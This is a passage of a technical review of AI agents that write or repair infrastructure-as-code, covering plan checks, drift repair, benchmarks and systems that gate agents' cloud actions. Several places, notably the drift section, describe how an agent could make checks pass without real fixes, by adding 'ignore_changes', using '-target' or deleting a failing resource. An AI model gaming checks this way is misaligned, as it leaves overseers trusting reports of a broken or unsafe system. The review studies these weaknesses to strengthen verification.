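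Trial deployment may have pushed some templates away from what a user would want. The most common error was a parameter without a value, often for a network or a login key. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models wrote templates as if these already existed and left the values for the user to fill in. The typical hint was to create the network or key in the template instead. That makes the template work in an empty account, but a company with an existing network would probably want its new servers there, not on a separate network where they can't reach anything on the existing one.

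The researchers also ran Checkov, a program with many ready-made security rules. The templates passed 75% of the individual checks, but only 8.4% of the templates with relevant rules passed all of them. These figures are compatible because a template with a 75% chance of passing each of nine independent checks would pass them all about 8% of the time. A failed check isn't always serious. For example, a temporary test server may not need the logging that a rule requires.

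The encryption change would pass a trial in an empty account, because there is no old database to lose and the trial would create a new, encrypted one. To expose the loss, the trial would have to start with an unencrypted database that contains data, then apply the new description to it. Acto found the same weakness in operators' tests, most of which started from a fresh installation.

### MACOG's evidence bundle

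After all these checks, a supervisor needs to know which ones ran and what they found. MACOG, a system described by Khan, Wasif and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code*, returns this information with the Terraform code. One of its eight agents turns the request into a graph of resources, and another writes the code from it. Others run the schema, policy and cost checks, or test the deployment in a simulated copy of AWS and in temporary accounts. If a check fails, MACOG maps the error to a small edit and tries again.

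The evidence bundle contains:

- the result of each policy rule, with the rule's identifier
- a cost estimate and the version of the price list
- logs from validation and the trial deployment
- the provider schemas used
- a comparison of the finished code with the original graph
- a summary of the repairs.

The bundle is meant to let an auditor verify the code offline before anyone applies it. This works well for the policy rules and the cost estimate, which the auditor can recompute. A deployment log is only a record, so the auditor has to trust whoever produced it or repeat the trial. If the agent misread the request when it derived the graph, the comparison with the graph would not reveal the error. Since the bundle comes from a sandbox, the auditor would still need a plan against the production state to see whether a change deletes a database.

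Khan and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 74.0% on the original IaC-Eval with MACOG, compared with 54.9% with retrieval. Without the trial deployments, the score fell to 56.9%, the largest drop from removing any one part. These results may be unreliable because Khan and colleagues call MACOG's scores "placeholder values" in the caption of the main results table, although they repeat them in the text and the other tables. They don't test whether the bundle helps anyone find mistakes.

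In the same paper, a language model also judged the answers. Given a few examples, GPT-5 wrote code that the judge approved in 68% of cases, but that passed the benchmark in 12.5%. If those figures are right, having a second model read the code is a poor substitute for running the checks.

### Repairs that look right

A company may also ask an agent to fix a description that has failed a security check. *IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) tests how often such repairs work. It uses 70 files from Checkov's test suite, 50 for Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, each of which breaks a different target rule. Three models each tried to repair every file in three ways, for 630 runs in total. A repair counts as verified if the file has valid syntax, no longer breaks the target rule and doesn't break any new ones.

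One file describes a server with an unencrypted disk. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed `associate_public_ip_address` from true to false and left the disk unencrypted. The edit looks like a sensible security improvement, so a hurried reviewer might accept it, but it could make a public website unreachable. Checkov still reported the unencrypted disk, and given that report, the model added the missing setting.

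All the Terraform repairs had valid syntax, but far fewer were verified:

| Model | General instruction | Rule and location given | With Checkov's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

The general instruction asked for a security fix without identifying the problem, so some of those models may have fixed a different one. But identifying the rule and the faulty resource made the results worse. Chauhan suggests this happened because the models had to return the whole file inside a JSON structure, which makes formatting mistakes more likely, and because they concentrated on one resource when others in the same file broke the same rule. On the simpler Kubernetes files, both Claude models fixed everything with every method.

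Feedback helped most on the second attempt, when Opus fixed 28 files after fixing 17 on the first. A third attempt fixed one more. Chauhan concludes that good checks matter more than a better model, since Maverick with feedback did better than Opus without it. But Checkov both supplied the feedback and graded the results, so the 92% measures how often Opus could satisfy Checkov. A different scanner, or an engineer who knew what the server was for, might reject some of those repairs.

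The three tests also have no frame condition. A model that deleted the faulty resource would leave a file with valid syntax, without the old problem and probably without any new ones. Chauhan measures how much of each file changed, but a large change doesn't count as a failure.

Missing encryption was the easiest problem to fix, since one line such as `encrypted = true` was usually enough, and 97% of repairs were verified after feedback. IaC-Guard-V checks only the file and never runs `terraform plan`. If the file described the shop's existing database, the corresponding one-line repair would pass all three tests, but applying it would delete the customers' orders.

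## Checking the live system after the change

A plan is a prediction that someone can compare with the live system after the apply. The simplest test is to compute the plan again and require it to be empty. If Terraform's new plan still contains a change, either the apply was incomplete or something has altered the system since.

### Is the second plan empty?

A script can run this test by reading the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. The three tools use different numbers:

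| Result | `terraform plan -detailed-exitcode` | `kubectl diff` | `ansible-playbook --check` |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differences | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Error | 1 | Above 1 | 2 for a failed task, 4 for an unreachable machine |

HashiCorp's Terraform returns a separate exit code for differences only with the option `-detailed-exitcode`. Without it, a plan with changes returns 0, just as an empty one does, so a pipeline that omits the option won't detect differences. An agent that uses several tools can also confuse their exit codes, since 1 means an error in Terraform but, according to Kubernetes' *kubectl diff*, a difference in Kubernetes.

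Ansible has no exit code for "changes needed", at least in the list that jwkenney compiled for version 2.9. In the forum thread *Change exit code of ansible-playbook if there are any changes*, a user wanted an automatic job to test whether production still matched its playbooks. They ended up searching the output of check mode for lines that begin with "changed:". This is a weaker test than an empty Terraform plan, because Ansible prints no such line for a module that doesn't support check mode. A playbook that sets a service to "restarted" can never pass this test, because it always reports a change.

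### What an empty plan leaves open

A plan can be empty even though someone has changed a setting that the description omits. Suppose the entry for the online shop's database doesn't specify how many days AWS should keep backups, and someone sets the number to zero by hand. The next plan will normally still be empty. HashiCorp's *Use health assessments to detect infrastructure drift* therefore recommends writing down every important setting, even when the provider's default is already right.

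The plan also misses anything outside the state file. HashiCorp's *Continuous validation* gives the example of user accounts that someone creates by hand in the cloud account. The plan would stay empty if an agent gave itself a second account with administrator rights, or if someone installed software inside a virtual machine.

Whoever writes a description can also set Terraform to ignore a difference. In HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform*, a server runs a different disk image from the one in the description, but its entry contains `ignore_changes = ["ami"]`, so Terraform reports "No changes. Infrastructure is up-to-date." The setting has good uses, such as letting an autoscaler control the number of servers. But an agent told to keep working until the plan is empty could get there by adding `ignore_changes` to whatever still differs. It could also run the plan with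 `-target`, which limits the comparison to chosen resources and their dependencies. A supervisor should check whether the agent has used either option.

Finally, an empty plan says nothing about whether the application works. Terraform has a separate feature for this, the `check` block, which can test the website itself:

```
check "site_responds" {
  data "http" "home" {
    url = "https://shop.example.com"
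  }
  assert {
    condition     = data.http.home.status_code == 200
    error_message = "The home page did not load."
  }
}
```

A status code of 200 means the web server returned the page normally. A failed check block only produces a warning and doesn't stop the run, so an agent has to read the output as well as the exit code. The check also covers only what its condition tests, so a shop whose home page loads but whose payment form is broken would pass.

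### A firewall rule changed by hand

*Drift* is a difference between the description and the live state caused by changes made outside the tool. HashiCorp's tutorial on health assessments gives a typical example. Administrators reach a company's servers by first logging in to a machine called a bastion host. Its firewall accepts SSH connections only from `192.80.0.0/16`, a range of 65,536 addresses that represents the company's network. Someone then uses the AWS console to replace that range with `0.0.0.0/0`, which covers every address on the internet.

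Suppose they did this at 2 a.m. during an outage, because the engineer on call was travelling and couldn't connect. The engineer fixed the outage, and everyone forgot about the rule. The next plan, in shortened form, is:

```
# aws_security_group.bastion will be updated in-place
    ~ cidr_blocks = ["0.0.0.0/0"] -> ["192.80.0.0/16"]
```

HashiCorp's hosted service can make this comparison automatically about once a day, so the bastion might be open to the internet for a day before anyone gets a notification. After a failed run, the service pauses these checks until someone fixes the problem and completes a successful run, so a lack of warnings may mean that the checks have stopped.

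One way to repair drift is to reapply the description, which here closes the bastion to outsiders again. The other is to update the description to match the live system, which would make `0.0.0.0/0` the official setting. HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* shows that a new plan reports no differences after the second repair either. So an empty plan can confirm that somebody has dealt with the drift, but not that they chose the right repair.

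Reapplying the description is clearly right for the bastion, but it took Reddit down on 11 August 2016. Engineers were moving ZooKeeper, the coordination service, to new infrastructure. Reddit's autoscaler used ZooKeeper's data to determine which servers were healthy, so the engineers first turned the autoscaler off by hand. According to *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*, the package management system detected the manual change and reversed it. The autoscaler started up, read the half-moved data and shut down many of the application and caching servers within 16 seconds. The site was down for more than an hour, The Register (2016) reported, and took about three hours to return to normal because the new caching servers started out empty. If the engineers had recorded "autoscaler off" in the description before the move, the package management system would have kept it off.

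Some changes made by hand are partly right and partly wrong. In HashiCorp's *Manage resource drift*, a server has one security group, which allows SSH on port 22. Someone creates a second group for web traffic on port 8080 and attaches it with AWS's command-line program. The command replaces the server's list of groups instead of adding to it, so the server loses SSH access by accident. Neither simple repair gives the right result:

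| Repair | Port 22 (SSH) | Port 8080 (web) |
|---|---|---|
| Reapply the old description | Open | Closed |
| Copy the live state into the description | Closed | Open |
| List both groups in the description, import the new one and apply | Open | Open |

HashiCorp uses the third repair, which requires knowing that whoever made the change wanted web traffic and didn't mean to remove SSH. The live state alone doesn't reveal this.

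The command `terraform apply -refresh-only` updates only the state file. The description keeps its old value, so the next ordinary apply will reverse any manual change. An agent that runs this command and reports that it has "accepted the drift" has preserved the emergency fix only until then.

### NSync: from logged changes to Terraform code

Updating a description by hand is slow, especially when the change created resources that Terraform doesn't know about. In *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025) describe NSync, a system they built to automate this work. Their interviews at a large cloud provider suggest that engineers often have good reasons to bypass Terraform. They may need to act fast in an emergency, try several settings without writing code for each, or turn on extra logging while they look for a fault, and nobody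 copies the changes back later.

NSync relies on the fact that every tool, including Terraform and the web console, changes the cloud through the same API. AWS can log these calls in a service called CloudTrail. NSync uses the log as follows:

1. It removes calls that only read information and, where a program retried a call, keeps only the final success.
2. A language model labels each remaining call as create, delete, update, attach or detach, and adds the identifier of the resource. For example, `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress` sounds as if it creates something, but it updates an existing firewall group.
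3. NSync combines the calls for each resource, so that attaching a disk and detaching it again cancel out. It doesn't rely on the order of the calls, because CloudTrail can log them out of order.
4. An agent edits the Terraform code, then reads a report of the differences that remain and where they are in the code. It repeats this until none are left.
5. The agent reviews its list of edits for anything unnecessary, and may save what it has learned about the project for next time.

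The report in step 4 replaces the ordinary plan, which lists the steps for undoing the outside change, as if the old configuration were correct. An agent without NSync's tools read ordinary plans and sometimes concluded that it should apply the old configuration, which was the opposite of its task.

Yang and colleagues built the benchmark from five public Terraform projects with between 47 and 1,930 resources. They created 372 cases of drift, mostly based on Amazon's instructions for routine operations. A language model wrote each change as a modified Terraform configuration, and the researchers deployed it from a separate workspace, so the original project had no record of it. This gave every case a known right answer. Depending on the project, the logs averaged between 183 and 3,736 events per case, and only about eight to ten of those events had changed anything. A repair counted as correct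 if the resulting plan was empty except for imports of new resources.

NSync and the ordinary agent both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| | Ordinary agent | NSync |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt | 49% | 80% |
| At least one correct attempt out of three | 71% | 97% |
| Tokens (units of text) processed per case | 690,000 | 470,000 |

The 80% figure is closer to what a user would get, because a user doesn't have the right answer to compare against and can't always tell which of three attempts is correct. An ordinary plan would show that an attempt got a setting wrong, but not that it overlooked a new server.

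When the researchers removed NSync's report of remaining differences on one of the projects, the success rate over three attempts fell from 98% to 60%. When they removed steps 2 and 3 instead, it stayed at 98%, but the agent processed about 30% more text. So it seems that most of the benefit comes from showing the agent a comparison that points in the right direction, and that reading the log carefully mainly saves money.

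NSync treats every outside change as one to keep. Given the open bastion, it would write `0.0.0.0/0` into the description, and the benchmark would count this as a success. Yang and colleagues leave the choice between keeping and reversing a change to future work. NSync also discards timestamps and treats account details as noise, although a person making that choice would want to know that a particular engineer opened the port at 2 a.m. during an outage. A team could limit the danger by running its policy checks, including a rule against opening SSH to all addresses, on NSync's output before merging the new code.

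### RIVA: when the checking tools are wrong

Both repairs depend on an accurate report of the live state. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) considers agents whose tools return wrong information without an error message. In its example, a tool called `ping_node` tests whether a machine is reachable, using a fixed list of one address per machine. If the router later assigns the addresses differently, a test of machine 1 reaches some other device, and the agent reports that machine 1 is healthy.

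RIVA therefore checks each property in more than one way. A *verifier agent* reads the description and picks a property to check. A second agent writes and runs a command to test it, then adds the result to a shared record. The verifier may draw a conclusion only when the record contains K different tests of that property. With K = 2, one test of the bastion's firewall might read the rule through AWS's API, and another might try to connect from outside the company network.

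Abuzakuk and colleagues tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft Research that puts faults into running applications. The agent has to detect a fault, locate it or explain its cause. To imitate a broken tool, the researchers made either the log tool or the metrics tool return an empty text. They ran every task five times with the model gpt-oss-120b and compared RIVA with a single agent that alternates between reasoning and using tools:

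| Tasks solved | All tools correct | Empty logs | Empty metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, K = 1 | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, K = 2 | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, K = 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues summarise the two conditions with broken tools as an improvement from 27.3% for the single agent to 50.0% for RIVA. But the broken tools hardly affected the single agent's average, and RIVA did better with them than without. The experiment therefore shows that RIVA solves more of these tasks, but it is weaker evidence that RIVA resists misleading tools. On fault-locating tasks, though, a broken tool cut RIVA's success rate from 40% to 20%.

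With working tools, the gain seems to come from requiring a second test. The researchers attribute most of it to splitting the job between two agents, but with K = 1 the same two agents do no better than one. Requiring a third test made performance much worse, because AIOpsLab doesn't offer three different ways to test the same thing and RIVA kept searching until it ran out of steps. A practical version would have to report a less certain conclusion when it runs out of tests, as Abuzakuk and colleagues also suggest.

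An empty log is also fairly easy to suspect. The wrong address in `ping_node` is harder to suspect because the result looks normal, and the experiment didn't include anything like it. The experiment also didn't measure how well RIVA compares a live system with a Terraform description. Abuzakuk and colleagues call for a benchmark closer to real deployments.

### Two agents and one virtual machine

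A check of the live state can be accurate and still be out of date a minute later if another agent is working on the same system. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, give an example with two agents and one virtual machine. Agent A has the job of deleting the machine permanently. Agent B has to replace it, which means deleting it and creating a new one. The result depends on whose deletion arrives first:

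| Step | B's deletion arrives first | A's deletion arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B deletes the machine | A deletes the machine |
| 2 | A's deletion fails because the machine is gone | B's deletion fails because the machine is gone |
| 3 | B creates the replacement | B creates the replacement |
| 4 | A tries again and deletes the replacement | – |
| Result | No machine, and B's work is lost | A new machine, and A's work is lost |

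In both cases, each agent can check its own result while it looks right. In the second, A could check after step 1, find no machine and report success. The error messages don't help much, because an agent can learn from them that the machine doesn't exist but not that another agent is replacing it. Terraform's lock would prevent the collision only if both agents ran Terraform with the same state file.

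Li and colleagues are building a system called CloudWeaver, which sits between the agents and the cloud provider's API. It keeps a shared graph of the resources and their connections, along with who changed each resource and why. Each agent sees only its own resources and those that others share with it. When an agent sends a request, CloudWeaver checks what it would affect before deciding whether to forward it.

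The first is a set of locks. A request to create a virtual machine takes an exclusive lock on the new machine and its network card, and a weaker lock on everything that contains them, including the subnet (a section of a network). Several requests can hold the weaker lock at once, so two agents can create machines in the same subnet at the same time. Deleting the subnet needs an exclusive lock on it, so it can't go ahead while someone is creating a machine there.

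The second mechanism reserves capacity. Suppose the account may use eight more processor cores in a region, and two agents each request a machine with six. The account has room for either machine but not both. CloudWeaver reserves six cores for the first request and holds back the second before it reaches the provider. If the first request fails, CloudWeaver releases the reservation. It does the same for the addresses in a subnet and the number of machines that may share a disk.

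When CloudWeaver holds back a request, it reports the disputed resource and the purpose of the blocking request. Agent A would then learn that B is replacing the machine, and could ask its user whether the deletion still makes sense. But CloudWeaver can't determine which agent should take priority. It follows a policy on whether to reject the blocked request, queue it or retry it. If it only queues A's deletion, the deletion will still destroy B's new machine. Each set of locks also covers only one API call, while B's replacement needs two, so A's request could arrive between them unless something keeps the machine reserved. Li and colleagues want agents to be able to submit multi-step plans in future, which might solve this.

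Their preliminary test used a different conflict and involved six operations on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Session A created a resource group (a container for related resources) and a network, and session C independently created its own of each. Sessions A and B then each added a subnet to A's network. The two subnets are separate resources, but Azure allows only one change to a network at a time.

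| Method | Time | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
| Everything that seems independent at once | 18.33 seconds | 5 of 6 |
| CloudWeaver | 25.55 seconds | 6 of 6 |

CloudWeaver ran C's work alongside A's but added the two subnets one after the other. This was 23% faster than doing everything in sequence and avoided the rejected request. But one short sequence of operations is very little evidence, and Li and colleagues didn't compare CloudWeaver with the obvious alternative of running everything at once and retrying the request that Azure rejected. A retry would probably have worked for the subnets, since the two agents' changes were compatible. With the virtual machine, however, agent A deleted the replacement because it retried.

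## Agents that write descriptions compared with agents that issue commands

The two agents that collided over a virtual machine sent commands straight to the cloud provider, which carried them out in the order they arrived. Some researchers propose removing that ability and having agents submit structured requests instead. Other software would then either carry out or reject each request. There are also good reasons to let an agent keep its shell, and the only study to compare the two methods directly had mixed results.

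### Requests instead of commands

Abebayew (2025), in *The Gatekeeper Knows Enough*, gives the agent a map of the system in JSON, with an entry for each component, such as a file. At first, many entries contain only a placeholder. The agent asks for details or changes by filling in an entry's request field with one of a few operations, such as provide, edit, write or delete. To delete a file, it would submit roughly this:

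```
"old.conf": {"request": {"delete": {}}}
```

Trusted software checks the request, carries it out and returns an updated map. An invalid request changes nothing. Abebayew argues that this is safer because an agent with a shell might run `rm -rf`, which deletes a whole directory tree without confirmation, while this agent can only request deletions. But a request to delete the wrong file is still valid, so the protection depends on the rules in the trusted software.

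Abebayew tested the idea with seven models on three programming tasks: renaming a function across several files, building a web component and collecting data from a website. The agent that wrote descriptions completed 73% of the work on average, against 55% for an ordinary agent that issued the same operations as direct commands. It also made fewer mistakes about the state of the system (0.8 per run instead of 3.4) and processed less than half as much text. But only the agent that wrote descriptions had the map, and Abebayew attributes most of its success to getting a fresh copy of the map after every action. A shell agent could have such a map too, and no test isolates the effect of the request format.

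In McCann's *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), the agent's program submits *intents*, each made up of an action, a target, parameters and context, for example "refund, order 4821, $300". A policy allows the intent, denies it or refers it to a person, and the software records every decision in a log that reveals later tampering. McCann's argument rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no software can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will stay within a refund limit, but checking whether one intent exceeds the limit takes a single comparison.

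The evidence is mostly mathematical. McCann presents 454 machine-checked theorems, including one that a program in this language can affect the outside world only through an approved intent. In a simulation of 200 refund requests, the agent submitted 847 intents. The policy allowed 423, denied 312 and referred 112 to a person. Replaying the log with a limit of $1,000 instead of $500 would have allowed 89 of the denied intents. McCann didn't compare this agent with one that issues commands.

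The theorem also holds for a policy that allows the action "run this shell script", even though checking the action against the policy can't establish what the script will do. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the permitted actions are narrow enough for their effects to be judged beforehand.

*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar idea to cloud accounts. The agent submits a proposal, and OpenKedge compares it with current information, such as which services depend on a server and how much traffic they have. If OpenKedge approves the proposal, it creates temporary credentials for one kind of action on one resource. AWS rejects anything else the agent tries with those credentials.

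In simulations, OpenKedge stopped an agent from deleting a server the agent wrongly considered unused, and from shrinking a cluster during peak traffic. One sample rule prevents an agent with a low trust score from changing a business's operating status within an hour of a person changing it. A similar rule could protect an engineer's emergency fix. These scenarios show that the rules can work, but not how often they would stop a real agent's mistakes. The credentials specify the action, resource and time, but not the result, so an agent with permission to resize a server for five minutes could still choose the wrong size.

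"Delete this file", "refund this order" and "terminate this server" are actions, although all three papers associate their requests with the declarative style. McCann acknowledges the difference, and sees intents as a way to authorise actions and desired-state tools as a way to make infrastructure converge. An intent is easier to check than a shell command because it has a fixed form and an explicit target, but it isn't necessarily safe to repeat. Submitting "refund $300" twice may pay the customer twice, while applying "order 4821 has a refund of $300" twice pays the customer once.

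*From Imperative to Declarative* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) comes closer to testing desired states. Its agent works in Microsoft Office and can state a result, such as "the scrollbar is at 80%", instead of dragging the scrollbar and checking the screen. For menus, it names the button it wants, and the software navigates to it. The success rate rose by 29.6 percentage points, from roughly 44% to 74%, and the agent needed 43.5% fewer steps. About 81% of the remaining failures came from planning or understanding the task, not from operating the program.

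Desired-state tools for servers have a similar effect, since they carry out the steps but can't correct a misreading. The gain over a shell would probably be smaller, though, because typing a command is much less work than clicking through menus.

### The case for commands

An agent with a shell can run almost any program on the machine, so it can search a log, trace a slow database query or perform one-off actions that have no end state. An agent that can only write descriptions is limited to what a tool's schema covers.

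Models have also been trained on more code in ordinary programming languages. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) describes good training data for infrastructure code as scarce and cloud providers' interfaces as quick to change. In *Vibenix*, Monis, Schwaighofer and colleagues (2026) also describe training data as scarce for specialised configuration languages in general. Jouini attributes GPT-4's lower score on Terraform than on Python to the declarative style itself, the number of resource types and the policy rules.

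Those two scores come from different tasks, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference is due to the language and how much to the difficulty of configuring a cloud. On IaC-Eval v2, GPT-4o did much better once it could look up the documentation, which suggests that many of its failures came from lacking facts about AWS. An agent needs many of the same facts to use AWS's command-line program.

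An agent that issues commands also sees the output and exit code of each one before it chooses the next, so it can adjust when a result is unexpected. An agent that writes a Terraform description can get early feedback from `terraform validate` and a plan, but it must apply the change to find out whether AWS accepts it.

### A direct comparison on Azure

Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents*, gave the same jobs on Microsoft's Azure cloud to four agents. (Yang later led the work on NSync.) One agent wrote Python programs with Azure's library, one wrote shell commands, one wrote Terraform and one clicked through Azure's web portal. The jobs all concerned virtual machines:

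- *Creating:* make one machine, make three on the same network, and connect three to a load balancer.
- *Updating:* attach a disk, turn on boot diagnostics, and change a machine from "standard" to "spot", a cheaper type that Azure can take back at short notice. The last change requires deleting the machine and creating it again.
- *Monitoring:* answer five questions, such as whether a machine is running, what its public address is and which disks it has.

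The researchers ran eight trials per task, with different prompts. A trial failed if it took more than 100 steps, where a step is a single action such as generating a script or clicking a button. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of steps in brackets:

| Agent | Creating | Updating | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 0.67 (4.5) | 0.67 (2.0) | 0.80 (1.25) |
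| Command line | 1.0 (1.6) | 0.67 (3.0) | 0.80 (1.0) |
| Terraform | 1.0 (2.0) | 0.33 (5.0) | 0.40 (2.5) |
| Web portal | 0.33 (46.0) | 0.67 (20.0) | 1.0 (2.75) |

The command-line and Terraform agents were equally reliable at creating machines. The command-line agent usually needed one step, and the Terraform agent needed two because it wrote the description and then deployed it.

The differences in the other columns may rest on very few tasks. Every rate for creating and updating is a multiple of one third, and every rate for monitoring is a multiple of one fifth, as they would be if there were three creation tasks, three update tasks and five monitoring tasks, each counted as solved or not. If so, the Terraform agent solved one of the three updates and each of the other agents solved two.

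The Terraform agent's one success was probably converting a machine to a spot machine, because Yang and colleagues report that it did better than the other agents on that task. It only had to edit one attribute, and Terraform deleted and re-created the machine. The other agents had to save an image of the machine, delete the machine and create a new one from the image, and they failed at saving the image.

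This result may make Terraform look better than it is. Replacing a machine normally loses any files on its disk, while the other agents were attempting a harder job that would have kept them. Yang and colleagues don't report checking for such files.

The two updates that the Terraform agent probably failed, attaching a disk and turning on diagnostics, look easier. Yang and colleagues blame the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, which was too small to hold Terraform's record of the existing resources. They expected longer windows to help, and models now have much longer ones.

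The poor monitoring score has a more lasting cause, which is that Terraform records which resources exist and how they are configured but gives little access to measurements of a running system. Finding out about a machine's disks took the Terraform agent eight steps and the command-line agent one. The Terraform agent also sometimes wrote code in a different language or called outdated methods, which a newer model would probably do less often. The web agent did best because the portal displays monitoring information, some of which, such as Azure's dashboard of service outages, is available only there.

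Three of the agents used Azure Copilot, a version of GPT-4 adapted to Azure, and the web agent used GPT-4o. No newer study seems to have given the same tasks to a shell agent and a Terraform agent. Li and colleagues, whose CloudWeaver coordinates changes from either source, cite the 2025 comparison in July 2026 but report no new one, so the success rates are a poor guide to current agents. The finding most likely to last is that a description helps when one edit replaces several dependent steps, but is of little use for finding out what a system is doing now.

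### Familiar languages, feedback and missing intentions

Newer studies of agents that write descriptions include no shell agent for comparison, but they test some of the arguments for commands. One such argument is that models do better in a familiar language. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) uses Amazon's Cloud Development Kit (CDK) with Python, which models know very well. Tarasova and colleagues call the CDK imperative, although running a CDK program generates a CloudFormation template, which is a desired-state description.

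In each of the 100 tasks, the model must add to an existing project, and tests then check the generated template without deploying it. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% on its first attempt. The researchers classed 40% to 85% of the errors, depending on the model, as syntax errors. These were mainly incorrect properties for AWS resources, so skill in Python is evidently not enough for a model to get a resource's settings right.

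A second attempt with full error messages raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 64%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 65% when it could also consult AWS's documentation. Tarasova and colleagues warn that the messages often contain the expected values, so a model may copy the answer without understanding its mistake. The paper appeared in June 2026, but none of the models tested is newer than May 2025.

Vibenix tests whether an agent can get quick feedback without working through a shell. Monis and colleagues' agent writes a Nix recipe for a piece of software, builds it in Nix's sandbox, reads the error log and edits the recipe, repeating this until the build succeeds. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it produced recipes that built for 95.3% of 466 projects, at an average cost of $0.14. Nearly all the successes came within five rounds. With the same model, an existing tool that writes each recipe only once succeeded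 on 5.6% of the 427 projects it could process.

Both tools write Nix, so the gap shows the value of feedback and of Vibenix's other aids, such as package searches, not the value of descriptions. But Nix makes the feedback more informative, because its sandbox causes a build to fail if the recipe omits a library the build needs. A shell agent that keeps installing packages until a program compiles may never learn which packages the program needed.

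A successful build did not reliably show that a package worked. The researchers checked 100 packages by hand and found that only 47% worked properly. In Vibenix's optional second stage, a model runs shell scripts on the finished package inside a virtual machine and suggests corrections. This can catch errors such as packaging a Python library as an application. With this stage, 82% of the packages worked, at a little more than twice the cost.

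The automatic checks that human maintainers had written for the same packages did not detect the improvement. Their pass rate was 86% without the extra stage and 85% with it. The Vibenix agent therefore needs to run commands to find out whether a package works, even though it changes the package only by editing a description.

In *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026), Grynets, Fursov and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT Codex 5.3, on three applications, each made of several cooperating programs. They removed the developers' deployment files and had the model write new ones from the remaining code. These included a file for Docker Compose, a tool that starts an application's containers from a description of them and their connections.

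The researchers tested each application with a request that had to travel through the whole application. In a voting application, for example, a vote had to pass through a queue, a background program and a database before it appeared on the results page. Two applications worked immediately, and the third worked after the researchers changed the Rust compiler from version 1.85 to 1.88.

The model found every service and port, and worked out from a file called `db/password.txt` how one application handled its database password. But in all three applications it put the containers on one network, whereas the developers had separated them. In the two applications with a separate back end, it also opened the back end's port to the host machine, although the developers had kept it internal.

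The code can show that a web server connects to a database, but it usually can't show which containers must never reach each other, so an agent would lack that information whether it writes a description or runs shell commands. A reviewer can notice the gap more easily in a description, such as a Compose file that defines no separate networks, than in a long list of commands. Grynets and colleagues suggest giving the model a short specification of such choices, but haven't tested whether it helps.

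### Commands for the change, a description for the check

Grynets and colleagues could run their voting test without knowing how the model had set up the application. An agent that works in a shell can be tested the same way. It makes the change with any commands it chooses, and a separate description, which it can't edit, is used only to test the result.

Suppose the agent has to set LC_ALL to "C" on a machine where `/etc/environment` contains:

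```
LANG=en_US.UTF-8
LC_ALL=en_US.UTF-8
LC_ALL_BACKUP=de_DE.UTF-8
```

Before the agent starts, a script saves a copy of this file. Afterwards, it runs three checks:

- *File:* the Ansible task with the pattern `^LC_ALL=`, run in check mode, reports "ok". This means that the last LC_ALL line reads `LC_ALL=C`.
- *Other variables:* every line for another variable is the same as in the saved copy.
- *Session:* a new login session for a user called `tester` prints "C" as the value of LC_ALL.

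Here are five things the agent might do:

| Agent's command | File | Other variables | Session |
|---|---|---|---|
| `echo 'LC_ALL=C' >> /etc/environment` | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `sed -i 's/^LC_ALL.*/LC_ALL=C/' /etc/environment` | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| `export LC_ALL=C` | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| `echo 'LC_ALL="C"' >> /etc/environment` | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| `echo 'export LC_ALL=C' >> ~tester/.profile` | Fail | Pass | Pass |

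The checks rightly accept the `echo` command in the first row, although it isn't idempotent. The `sed` command's pattern lacks the equals sign, so it also matched the LC_ALL_BACKUP line and destroyed it. Only the comparison with the saved copy reveals this error.

The `export` command affects only the agent's own shell and the programs it starts. If the agent tests its work by printing LC_ALL in the same shell, it will see "C" and may honestly report success. The separate checks catch the mistake because they don't use that shell.

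The last two commands give identical results, but only the first is correct. The file check, like Astrogator, wrongly rejects its quotation marks in `LC_ALL="C"`. The second changes the setting only for `tester`, the one user whose session the script examines. Running the session check with a newly created user would distinguish the two, because that user would get the value from `/etc/environment` but not from `tester`'s profile.

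With this arrangement, the agent can still do anything the shell allows, and it doesn't need to know Ansible. The main weakness is that the checks run after the change. The saved copy is enough to restore a text file, but for a database the agent should work on a disposable copy first. A command that works on the disposable copy may behave differently on the real machine, so the checks have to run again after the real change.

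The agent's commands aren't necessary for LC_ALL, because the file check is an Ansible task that would make the change if run without check mode. Separate checks are more useful when people can state a condition, such as "the home page loads within one second", that no module can bring about. An agent may have to try several repairs to meet that condition, and a short test can measure the result whichever repair it chooses.

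No study seems to compare this arrangement with the other two for agents in a shell. SWE-InfraBench comes fairly close because its tests are separate from the code the model writes, but those tests examine a generated template, not a live system.

### How far a shell script can be verified

A check after the change covers one run on one machine. Verifying the commands themselves would cover every starting state. Rehearsal does this for Puppet manifests without shell steps. The CoLiS project, the largest attempt to do it for shell scripts, studied the Linux distribution Debian. Debian's packages contain *maintainer scripts*, which run with full administrator rights whenever someone installs, updates or removes a package. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* counts 28,814 of them, almost all in shell.

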